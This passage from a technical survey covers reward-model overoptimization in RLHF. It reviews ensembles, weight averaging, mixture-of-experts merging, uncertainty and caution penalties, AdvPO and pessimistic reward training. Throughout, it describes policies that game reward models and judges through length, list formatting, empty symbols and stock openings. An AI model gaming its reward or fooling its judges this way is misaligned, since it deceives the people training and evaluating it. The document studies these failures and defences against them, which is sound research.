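Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The ensemble may be worth somewhat more than this, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. In a separate test on math problems, an ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. No other way of combining the scores did detectably better than taking their mean.

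Using models from different developers does not eliminate shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges were independent. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

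These judges assessed a fixed set of items. Training would push a policy toward the cases they all get wrong, so unanimity could be even less reliable during training. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

### When the designer misjudges what is cheap to fake

An employer with wrong beliefs about gaming faces a problem similar to the one described in *Helping or Herding?*, although the paper does not mention strategic classification. In the earlier example, the employer scored candidates on a work sample (weight 3, price 1 per point) and a questionnaire (weight 1, price 0.2 per point). Candidates who would spend up to 2 gamed the questionnaire, and the employer had to raise the cutoff by 10.

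Now suppose the employer wrongly believes that a questionnaire point also costs 1. She concludes that the work sample is the better target for gaming and that gaming it can add at most 6 points. She raises the cutoff by 6 and wrongly hires everyone who started up to 4 points below the true cutoff. Asking five analysts doesn't help if they all assume the same wrong cost, because they will all recommend 6, and the mean, median and most cautious recommendation will also be 6. If even one analyst knows the real cost, the most cautious recommendation is 10. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst-case method is likewise only guaranteed to protect the employer if the costs it considers include the real one.

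Unlike the employer, who misjudges how hard a feature is to fake, reward models misjudge how much a feature is worth. Their errors do damage when the features they overrate are also easy for a policy to produce, as length and list formatting are. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested both factors with policies that tried to fool judge models using tricks such as empty symbols or stock openings. A policy's choice of trick depended on how often the judge wrongly accepted it and how readily the policy produced it. In 5 of 12 main runs, the winning trick ranked first on neither measure. The employer's candidates likewise chose the questionnaire for its combination of weight and ease of faking, although the work sample had more weight. A developer who looks only for the judge's worst error may therefore guard against a hack that the policy doesn't adopt.

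### Attempts to make the members differ

Pretraining five models from scratch is expensive, but developers can start from existing models that were pretrained separately. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. Switching to a different set of comparisons made little difference.

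More data brought the two reward models closer together, and the difference mostly disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Using different base models therefore adds variety, but less as the preference data grows. Reward models with different values don't necessarily make independent errors, though. If the comparison data favors longer responses, reward models built on any base can learn that bias.

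Training members on different data makes them differ more, but each learns from less data, and the approach has had limited success. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the training process four times, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and fitting a new reward model each round. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores from all the rounds did not clearly improve on using the newest model alone, and a single model trained on all the comparisons did best. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores came close to the result of training one model on all the comparisons.

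*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result for separate data, though its policies reward one another's math answers by voting instead of using reward models. Giving each policy its own questions produced more diversity than dividing up the responses to shared questions. The full method, which also adjusts the rewards and selects which responses to train on, improved on the best self-rewarding baseline by 6.2% but stayed 3.6% below training on true answers. In controlled tests, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, which supports caution when the voters disagree.

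A third approach changes the training objective. Zhai and colleagues, for example, trained the adapters in their ensemble to have different weights. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) warns that networks with different weights can still compute the same function, and so make the same errors, and it argues for making the outputs differ instead. If reward models gave different scores to unusual responses, a pessimistic rule would discourage the policy from producing them, including the good ones, and the labels would still not show which reward model was right.

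None of these experiments tested whether greater diversity would stop the list, length or missing-number hacks.

### Correcting the shared error directly

If every member has learned to reward length, a developer can change the training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred responses are longer, a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting words. They added comparisons that use responses written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, whatever their lengths, and two responses written for other prompts count as a tie. Length and formatting alone do not predict the winner in these added pairs.

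The augmented data raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with this reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 33.5%. Liu and colleagues argue that their data removes the influence of such features altogether, but the original comparisons remain in the data, so a flexible model could still learn to prefer the longer of two relevant answers.

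*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training loss instead. The method trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, then uses the decoder's error to adjust the reward model's training. Padding and flattery carry little information about the prompt, so they should not help the decoder. The decoder favored an original answer over a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. The full method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder's error is a misleading signal for safety, because a refusal can look off-topic, so the method ignores it when it conflicts too strongly with the human label.

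Both methods assume that a good response can be recognized by its connection to the prompt. They would not obviously help with news summaries that leave out numbers, since those summaries are still about the right article.

Developers can check some answers against the truth without knowing which features are spurious. In the math experiment of *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaging four evaluators did not prevent a late collapse in accuracy. When the policy served as its own evaluator, showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of training prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly. Math answers are easy to check, but for summaries and advice a developer would need new human judgments.

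## Averaging the weights of reward models

Running every member of an ensemble on every response takes a lot of compute. In *WARM* (short for "weight averaged reward models"), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduce this by averaging the parameters, or weights, of several reward models and training the policy against the single resulting model. In their experiments, this delayed overoptimization and worked better than averaging the scores of two models.

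### From several reward models to one

Ramé and colleagues start with a pretrained language model that has also been trained on demonstrations. They freeze it and train only a scoring head, which every reward model then starts with. Next, they fine-tune the whole model several times on the same comparisons, changing the data order and some settings each time. The learning rate varies by up to a factor of ten. Runs can also start from different checkpoints, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of training on demonstrations.

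If φᵢ is the list of all the parameters of reward model i, the final model has the parameters

φ_avg = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M.

The averaged model is the same size as each of the originals and runs just as fast, but the developer still has to train all of them. In their main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on a separate test set, and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten.

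### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that works badly, even if both originals work well. Suppose a tiny reward model has two internal units and scores a response by its correctness minus its repetitiveness. In one copy, the first unit detects correctness and has an output weight of +1, and the second detects repetition and has an output weight of −1. In another copy, the two units are swapped. The two copies agree on the score of every response. But averaging their parameters gives both units an output weight of zero, so the merged model scores every response zero.

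Averaging works only between networks that have a property called linear mode connectivity. Two reward models have it if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

Acc( (1 − λ)·φ₁ + λ·φ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂),

where Acc is accuracy on held-out comparisons. In other words, a model anywhere on the straight line between the two is at least as accurate as the matching average of their accuracies.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model usually meet this condition, because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance and leaves them in the same low-error region. Networks trained from scratch do not meet it, even if they start from the same random parameters. The shared scoring head also helps, since a randomly initialized head would distort the language model's internal features early in training.

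When the models are close together, averaging their parameters is nearly the same as averaging their scores. Write each model as φᵢ = φ_avg + δᵢ, so that the differences δᵢ add up to zero. For small differences,

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ_avg) + ∇r · δᵢ,

where ∇r is the rate at which the score changes with the parameters. Averaging over the models cancels the last term and leaves r(φ_avg). Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods were almost equally accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies. Both improved on the individual models by less than a percentage point, from a base of about 76%.

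The members still have to differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues gained less from averaging two checkpoints from a single run than from averaging two from separate runs. But the members can't differ in pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*.

### Mislabeled examples

Averaging the models' weights is close to averaging their scores, but it gives less influence to features that only some runs have learned. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer reward model, in which the first layer either detects a feature or ignores it, and the second gives each detected feature a weight. Suppose one model out of five has learned a certain feature, with a detector of strength 1 and a weight of 1, while the other four have zeros in both places. Averaging the five scores counts the feature at 1/5. Averaging the parameters gives a detector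 of strength 1/5 and a weight of 1/5, so the feature counts at their product, 1/25.

More generally, if a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, averaging scores multiplies the feature's influence by p, and averaging weights multiplies it by p². With L layers, averaging weights would multiply it by pᴸ. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods.

Ramé and colleagues apply this to mislabeled comparisons. A model can fit a wrong label only by memorizing incidental details of the example, and they argue that this memorization differs from run to run. Averaging weights should therefore suppress these details more than averaging scores does.

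To test the argument, they swapped a quarter of the training labels and compared the two methods on pairs of reward models. The weight average agreed with the swapped labels less often than the score average did, by at most about six percentage points, and was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training examples. It did as well or slightly better on new comparisons of the same kind, and it did better on summaries from unfamiliar policies, by at most about two points.

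Much of the memorization remained. With one pair of models, both methods still agreed with roughly 45% to 49% of the swapped labels, while a model that had memorized nothing would have agreed with only about 23%, assuming it was as accurate on these examples as on held-out ones. In theory, the effect should be larger with more models, since two runs can reduce a feature's influence to no less than a quarter. Random swaps are also the easiest errors for this method to remove, because they follow no pattern that every run could learn. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce a bias that every run shares, such as a preference for length.

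### The summarization experiments

The task was to summarize Reddit posts. A large PaLM language model, rather than people, labeled the training comparisons. It generated reasoning about each pair of summaries before choosing one, and it was given each pair in both orders to prevent a bias toward whichever summary came first. The reward models were the smallest PaLM models in the experiment.

Ramé and colleagues used two automatic judges. The first was a larger reward model with separate pretraining, which was 80.1% accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies. They call its score the control reward. The second was the large PaLM model that had labeled the training data, and its pairwise comparisons of summaries provided the win rates. As in the gold-model experiments, a high win rate therefore means that the source of the training labels preferred the policy's summaries, and any bias in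 that model's preferences counted as quality.

The best-of-n experiments selected from 8 summaries generated by a PaLM policy and from up to 1,000 generated by a T5 policy. Summaries selected by averaging two reward models' weights earned a higher control reward than those selected by averaging the same models' scores or by using either model alone. Averaging six models' weights was better still. Summaries selected this way beat randomly picked ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons, and no other method won more than half of its comparisons against them. The ranking of the methods was the same when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

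In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, the control reward rose and then collapsed. Averaging two models' scores did little to delay the collapse. Averaging the weights of the same two models gave clearly higher control rewards, and averaging six raised the control reward further and delayed its fall. Averaging ten delayed the fall even more, but the peak was no higher than with six. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, averaging six models again worked better than averaging two.

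The policy trained on six averaged models did best after 3,500 steps, when it beat the reference policy in 99.8% of comparisons. It also won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. This gain was large even though the averaged reward model was only slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons. Coste and colleagues had likewise found that held-out performance poorly predicted which reward models would be overoptimized.

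The averaged model withstood more optimization than a single model, so it worked best with a weaker KL penalty. A strong penalty kept the policy from making full use of the averaged model.

These experiments don't show whether averaging weights is better than averaging scores with more than two models, because Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two to limit computation. The results for six and ten models therefore combine the effect of averaging weights with the effect of having more models. For a developer with a fixed amount of computation for running reward models, however, comparing six averaged models with two separate ones gives the separate ones an advantage, since running them takes twice as much computation as running the averaged model.

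Ramé and colleagues suggest that ten models did no better than six at the peak because the last four were less accurate. Diminishing returns may also have contributed. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound for best-of-n sampling with averaged scores. Apart from any offset that is the same for every response to a prompt, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√( 2 · v · log n ),

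where v is the variance of the averaged score's error. (The theorem assumes that very large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution.) If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.56, as the earlier estimate for four other reward models implied, averaging two models lowers v by 22%, six by 37% and ten by 40%. Going from six to ten therefore gains very little.

The bound also suggests why averaging delays overoptimization but does not prevent it. With six such models, the bound at about 55,000 draws is the same as with one model at 1,000. The policy can search much longer before the errors become as large, but they still grow as it searches. This calculation applies to averaged weights only to the extent that they behave like averaged scores, and reinforcement learning does not have a fixed number of draws.

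### A better estimate with the same threshold

Ramé and colleagues do not discuss strategic classification, and their method doesn't closely match either of its main prescriptions. In the employer example, it would be like giving each candidate six tests and averaging the results, while leaving the cutoff at 60. The average measures a candidate's current performance more accurately. But a candidate who started at 55 and bought 5 points of coaching performs at 60 on all six tests, so the employer still hires him.

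Weight averaging does not act like a raised threshold, which needs a deduction for gaming, because it deducts nothing for uncertainty. It can even make a reward less cautious than the mean of the scores. In the earlier example, five reward models scored three responses. All five gave A about 2. Four gave B a score of 4 and the fifth gave it −3. C had the same scores as A except that one model gave it 9. If the outlying scores for B and C each come from a feature that only one model has learned, the two-layer theory gives the following rewards.

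| Response | Mean score | Worst case | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.6 | −3 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

If C has fooled one model, averaging the weights nearly removes the error. But if the fifth model has found a real flaw in B, averaging nearly removes that warning too. Weight averaging gives a lone low score less influence than the mean does, whereas a pessimistic rule gives it more. Weight averaging therefore relies on what most runs learn being right.

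Weight averaging does not anticipate the policy's responses either, as a strategy-aware rule would. The averaged models all learn from comparisons collected before the policy starts to optimize against them. The experiments came closest to this kind of anticipation when choosing which models to average, because the test set used to rank them included summaries from policies already trained with RLHF. The single-model baselines were chosen from the same ranking, so this gave averaging no special advantage.

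Weight averaging is more loosely connected to the formula of Shrivastava and colleagues, in which a feature is worth gaming if its weight is high relative to the difficulty of changing it. Averaging lowers the weight of features that few runs have learned, and some of these may be easy for a policy to produce. But the reduction does not depend on how easy a feature is to produce, so an easy feature that every run overrates, such as length, keeps its full weight.

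Merging the reward models into one also removes the disagreement that an uncertainty penalty is based on. A developer could keep the original models and occasionally check how much they disagree on samples of the policy's output. This would take much less compute than running them at every step, though Ramé and colleagues did not test it.

### Merging experts within one reward model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), first published in December 2025, creates the variety inside a single reward model. It uses a mixture of experts, in which some layers each have several versions, called experts, and a small router chooses which experts process each word or word fragment.

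Fu and Xue copy the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts. One expert is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining 25%. After training the model on preference comparisons, they average the experts' weights to recover a model of the original size. In the average, the always-active expert keeps its 75% share, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets the shares of the others. All eight experts start as identical copies, so they have the common origin that averaging requires.

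The main test used a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model as the gold model. When a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged models, it also fell after its peak but stayed well above the ordinary model's level. The merged models trained with four or six active experts generally led to higher gold rewards than a weight average of three reward models, or an ensemble of four using the mean, worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score.

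Another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, then compared the resulting policies' answers. The table gives the results for the version with six active experts.

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Policy trained on one ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy trained on the mean of four | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
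| Policy trained on the worst case of four | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Policy trained on the uncertainty-weighted score of four | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The gains over the ensembles are small, and the version with four active experts lost to the mean in 17.1% of comparisons and won in 11.8%. Fu and Xue did not include a policy trained on averaged reward models in these comparisons, so the gold rewards are the only evidence that their method improves on that of Ramé and colleagues. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, and may share some of their errors.

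The reward models were also weak. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The mean of four reached 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%, a 2.6-point difference that chance alone could explain with 500 test comparisons. It is therefore uncertain whether the method would help a reward model that was already good.

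The benefit did not always come from the merging itself. With six active experts, the merged model led to a higher peak in gold reward but then a decline, while gold reward generally kept rising with the unmerged version. When Fu and Xue reduced the permanent expert's share from 75% to 10%, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell. A share of 50% gave the highest final gold reward.

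The time required is easier to judge. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble. The merged model then scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary model, while the ensemble took 1,544.

### Use in released models

At least two developers have released language models trained with averaged reward models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that the company averaged models from experiments with different data or settings at each stage of post-training, including reward modeling. It cites general work on weight averaging and does not present the step as a defense against reward hacking.

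Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes averaging language models from runs with different settings, but describes the reward model only as about ten times larger than the policy and better suited to conversation. The company's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explicitly describes using weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, in the reinforcement learning of its 1 to 27 billion parameter models. The method was an improved version of that of Ramé and colleagues, though the report does not explain the improvements. Other rewards came from running code and from checking math answers against known solutions. Because Google DeepMind also made several other changes to training, the contribution of reward model averaging cannot be determined from the benchmark gains over Gemma 2.

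## Uncertainty penalties without an ensemble

In an ensemble, differences between the members' scores indicate uncertainty. A developer with a single reward model, or with several merged into one, needs another way to tell which scores to distrust. She can check whether a response resembles those the language model usually produces, or calculate how precisely the comparison data determine its score. She can also train the reward model to give low scores wherever the data are consistent with them.

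### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes give an agent a curiosity bonus for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly, because a bad prediction suggests the situation is new. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns this bonus into a penalty, called caution, for best-of-n sampling.

They freeze the first ten layers of the reward model and take the output of the tenth, T(x, y), a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response. A lighter network, P, learns to predict this list. It trains on up to 5,000 examples, which are ordinary prompts with the language model's own answers, so it needs no human labels. P predicts well on answers like these and badly on unfamiliar ones. Best-of-n sampling then returns the response with the highest value of

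r(x, y) − λ · ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²,

where the last factor is the sum of the squared prediction errors. Computing the penalty takes roughly as much work as scoring the response a second time.

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question up to 512 times. P was trained only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

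| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, overoptimization lost 7.7 points without the penalty and 1.5 with it. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model, whose scores did more harm than good. Yu and colleagues put both quantities on the same scale and varied λ from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). Even on GSM8K, the penalty needed more weight than the reward, and λ values of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best. If λ divides the weight between the two, the penalty counted four times as much as the reward at 0.8.

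Part of the gain came from formatting. The instructions required the model to end with its answer in a fixed format. For one problem, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long explanation with the wrong answer and without the required ending. The penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer, and that the penalty helps by filtering out those in the wrong format. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

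Accuracy depends on what P predicts. Replacing the reward model's layers with a randomly initialized network as the target lowered GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% for the standard version to 74.9% with λ = 0.8. A more powerful P was no better. It predicted the target more accurately, but did so even on unfamiliar responses, which made its errors less useful for detecting them.

Yu and colleagues did not compare caution directly with ensembles, which they think require too much computation. They did compare it with three other modifications of best-of-n sampling, and its accuracy held up better than theirs as n grew. In principle, caution can detect some errors that an ensemble misses. A network trained on summaries of normal length would probably make poor predictions for one with 1,000 extra characters, even if every reward model in an ensemble overrated it. But caution does not protect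 against a hack that is already common in the language model's ordinary output.

### The linear case

*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of normally distributed features, and its true quality is a weighted sum of a few of them. The learned reward weights those features correctly but wrongly adds a weighted sum of the others.

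Suppose the spurious part has ρ times the variance of the true part. Ordinary best-of-n sampling then achieves, on average, a fraction

1 / √(1 + ρ)

of the best true quality among the n responses. With ρ = 1 this is 71%, regardless of n. The best available quality grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log n), so the shortfall grows at the same rate. With caution and a large enough λ, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit for every n. The fraction achieved therefore approaches 100%.

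The theorem does not cover the failure seen in the experiments. In its setting, ordinary best-of-n sampling makes true quality rise more slowly but never makes it fall, as Gao and colleagues had explained for independent normal noise. The proof also assumes that the irrelevant features do not vary in P's training data, although in the experiments P trained on the language model's ordinary output. Finally, the proof uses a random network as the target, the version that worked badly in practice.

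### Uncertainty from the last layer

A reward model usually ends with a weighted sum. The language model turns a prompt x and response y into an embedding e(x, y), which is a list of features, and the score is φ · e(x, y), where φ contains one weight per feature. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) introduce AdvPO, a method that estimates how uncertain these weights are and uses the estimate to train the policy.

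The uncertainty of a score is

U(x, y) = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ),

where M is the sum of e·eᵀ over all responses in the comparison data, plus a small constant on the diagonal that makes it invertible. The number b sets how cautious the estimate is. As an invented example, suppose the embedding has two features. Over the whole data set, the squares of the first feature add up to 100, those of the second add up to 4, and the two are uncorrelated. A response with a value of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second has an uncertainty of b · √(1/100), or 0.1b. If the values are the other way round, the uncertainty is b · √(1/4), or 0.5b, because the data contain less of the second feature.

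A developer can compute M⁻¹ once and then add U to any existing reward model with little extra computation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in an infinitely wide network's score is at most U plus a constant. The constant covers errors in the embedding, so U reflects only errors in the final weights.

U can also be too low, because Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences between paired responses, while M includes each response separately. If every response in the data is equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about how much politeness is worth, but politeness still counts as well covered in M.

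### One worst case for the whole policy

AdvPO doesn't subtract U from each response's reward. It considers every set of weights φ within a certain distance of the estimate φ̂, and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them:

max over π of min over φ of E[ φ · e(policy) ] − E[ φ · e(reference) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The reference responses in the second term can be any acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues used the preferred responses in their data when measuring overoptimization. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. If the distance limit is √( (φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ) ≤ b, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the worst value directly:

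φ̂ · g − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ).

AdvPO averages the embeddings before applying the penalty, so opposite deviations cancel. In the two-feature example, suppose half the policy's responses are one unit above the reference average on the second feature and half are one unit below. A separate penalty for each response, measured from that average, would be 0.5b, but AdvPO's penalty is zero. No single error in the weights can overrate both halves, so this policy needs no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

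This structure resembles the remedy of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, who choose one worst cost function for a whole population of subjects, although Zhang and colleagues do not cite strategic classification. Both face the same trade-off. If b is too small, the true weights may lie outside the region, and if it is too large, the policy learns little. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of b² and kept one at which the policy's uncertainty stopped rising and its reward on held-out prompts was highest.

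The first experiments with AdvPO used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, with 30% of the labels flipped and no KL penalty. On both dialogue and Reddit summaries, ordinary PPO overoptimized, while AdvPO stayed closer to the reference policy and kept a high gold reward. The uncertainty U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together had slightly more parameters than the proxy, tracked the gap less well. On summaries, disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five such models.

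Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared finished policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. Each cell shows how often AdvPO won and lost.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
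| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| U subtracted from each response's reward | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Penalty from five LoRA reward models | 65.5%, 19.0% | 84%, 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's gain over PPO seems to come from the reference responses. Its lead shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too, and a 16-point lead on 100 posts could be due to chance.

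The comparison with the three-model ensemble matches the total number of parameters, so it also compares one larger reward model with three smaller ones. *Helping or Herding?* had already found that a single larger model can do better than an ensemble of small ones. A penalty from three 7-billion-parameter models would have been a fairer test of the uncertainty estimates, but it would have needed three times the memory. The LoRA ensemble's poor performance is harder to explain, since Zhai and colleagues had found that the same kind of penalty eliminated overoptimization.

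### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduce pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which requires no uncertainty estimate, in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They first train an ordinary reward model, then continue training it in a game against best-of-n sampling. This produces a single reward model whose scores are already cautious.

During the game, the reward model r minimizes

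w · ( E[ r(x, best of n) ] − E[ r(x, reference response) ] ) + comparison loss,

where "best of n" is the response that r itself scores highest and w sets the degree of pessimism. At each step, the language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks one. Training lowers the score of that response relative to a reference response, while the comparison loss keeps the model consistent with the human judgments. Xu and colleagues set w to 0.1.

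If the winner is a hack unlike anything in the comparison data, lowering its score barely affects the comparison loss, so the score falls until another response takes its place. If the winner resembles responses that labelers preferred, lowering its score would make the model mispredict those judgments, and the resulting rise in the comparison loss limits how far the score falls.

PET is close to strategic empirical risk minimization, because in both the designer repeatedly works out the best response to the current rule and trains on it. But a classifier's designer has the true label of each subject who games the rule. PET has no label for the highest-scoring response, so it lowers that response's score whether the response is good or bad, and relies on the older comparisons to protect good ones. For a classifier, Geary and colleagues had to compute how a subject's response shifts when the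 rule changes. PET can skip this calculation because, except at a tie, the top score changes at the same rate as the score of the response that currently holds it.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as with any other reward model, provided the comparison data cover the responses that the other model would select. Their upper bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but it also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where all scores lie between −R and R. With R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so even with a million comparisons the bound would exceed the whole range of scores. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what the method needs than for guaranteeing how well it works in practice.

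### Doing without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues claim that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They tested this with 1-billion-parameter models that summarized Reddit posts, and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare those summaries with human-written ones. The table gives each policy's win rate, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

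| Reward used by PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, but the one trained on the pessimistic reward did not, even though it moved much further from the reference policy than the 3.2 nats that best-of-64 sampling can reach. At least in this experiment, the protection learned in the game therefore extended to far stronger optimization.

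The result supports the claim that PET can replace the KL penalty but does not show that PET works much better. The best policy with the ordinary reward was only 0.6 points behind. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the PET policy's win rates ranged from 50.1% to 72.0%. Its advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing a movie review in a positive tone. The PET policy's continuations had an average likelihood of positive sentiment of 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for direct preference optimization. The classifier that measured sentiment had also labeled the training data, so this test had a known true reward.

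PET also improved best-of-n sampling. With 16 to 128 summaries per post, the win rate was between 36.6% and 39.2% with the pessimistic model, and rose from 28.4% to 34.2% with the ordinary model. Because the ordinary model's win rate was still rising at 128 summaries, this test shows that PET selected better summaries, but not that it prevented overoptimization.

Xu and colleagues did not compare PET with an ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that policies trained on pessimistic ensembles still overoptimized without a KL penalty. This suggests that PET may be more robust, but the two experiments used different tasks, models and judges.

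### What a penalty costs

Like the variance penalty, a penalty for unfamiliarity raises the threshold separately for each response. Just as the employer's higher cutoff burdened qualified candidates, this penalty lowers the scores of good but unusual responses, so the policy learns not to produce them.

Suppose a routine answer scores 6 and has a prediction error of 0. A hack scores 9, and an original answer that is better than the routine one scores 8. If both have a prediction error of 2, the hack ranks below the routine answer only when λ is above 1.5, and the original answer ranks above it only when λ is below 1, so no value of λ ranks both correctly. If the original answer's prediction error were 1, any λ between 1.5 and 2 would work. The penalty helps only to the extent that hacks are more unusual than good answers, just as the employer's cutoff worked only when every candidate faced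 the same price for coaching.

The proof of the linear theorem shows that the average shortfall with caution is at most the average penalty on the best response, plus a small allowance for errors in estimating how unusual a response is. Caution can penalize the best response for unusual features that are irrelevant to its quality.

Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the language model's own. They argue that it rejects some better responses because it treats all unusual ones alike. Their penalty is more selective because it depends on features of the reward model, but it has a milder form of the same weakness. This weakness may be hard to see on math problems, because a typical answer is a good choice when the model usually solves the problem correctly. If the model solves a problem only once in 500 attempts, the correct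 solution could be among the most unusual.

PET's results give more direct evidence of excessive caution. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, so the penalty removed improvements that the reward model had scored correctly. AdvPO limits this problem by measuring deviation from good reference responses. A policy that moves toward those responses receives a smaller penalty, even if they are unlike most of the comparison data.

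Unusual prompts are less of a problem, because an extra penalty shared by every response to a rare question doesn't change their ranking.

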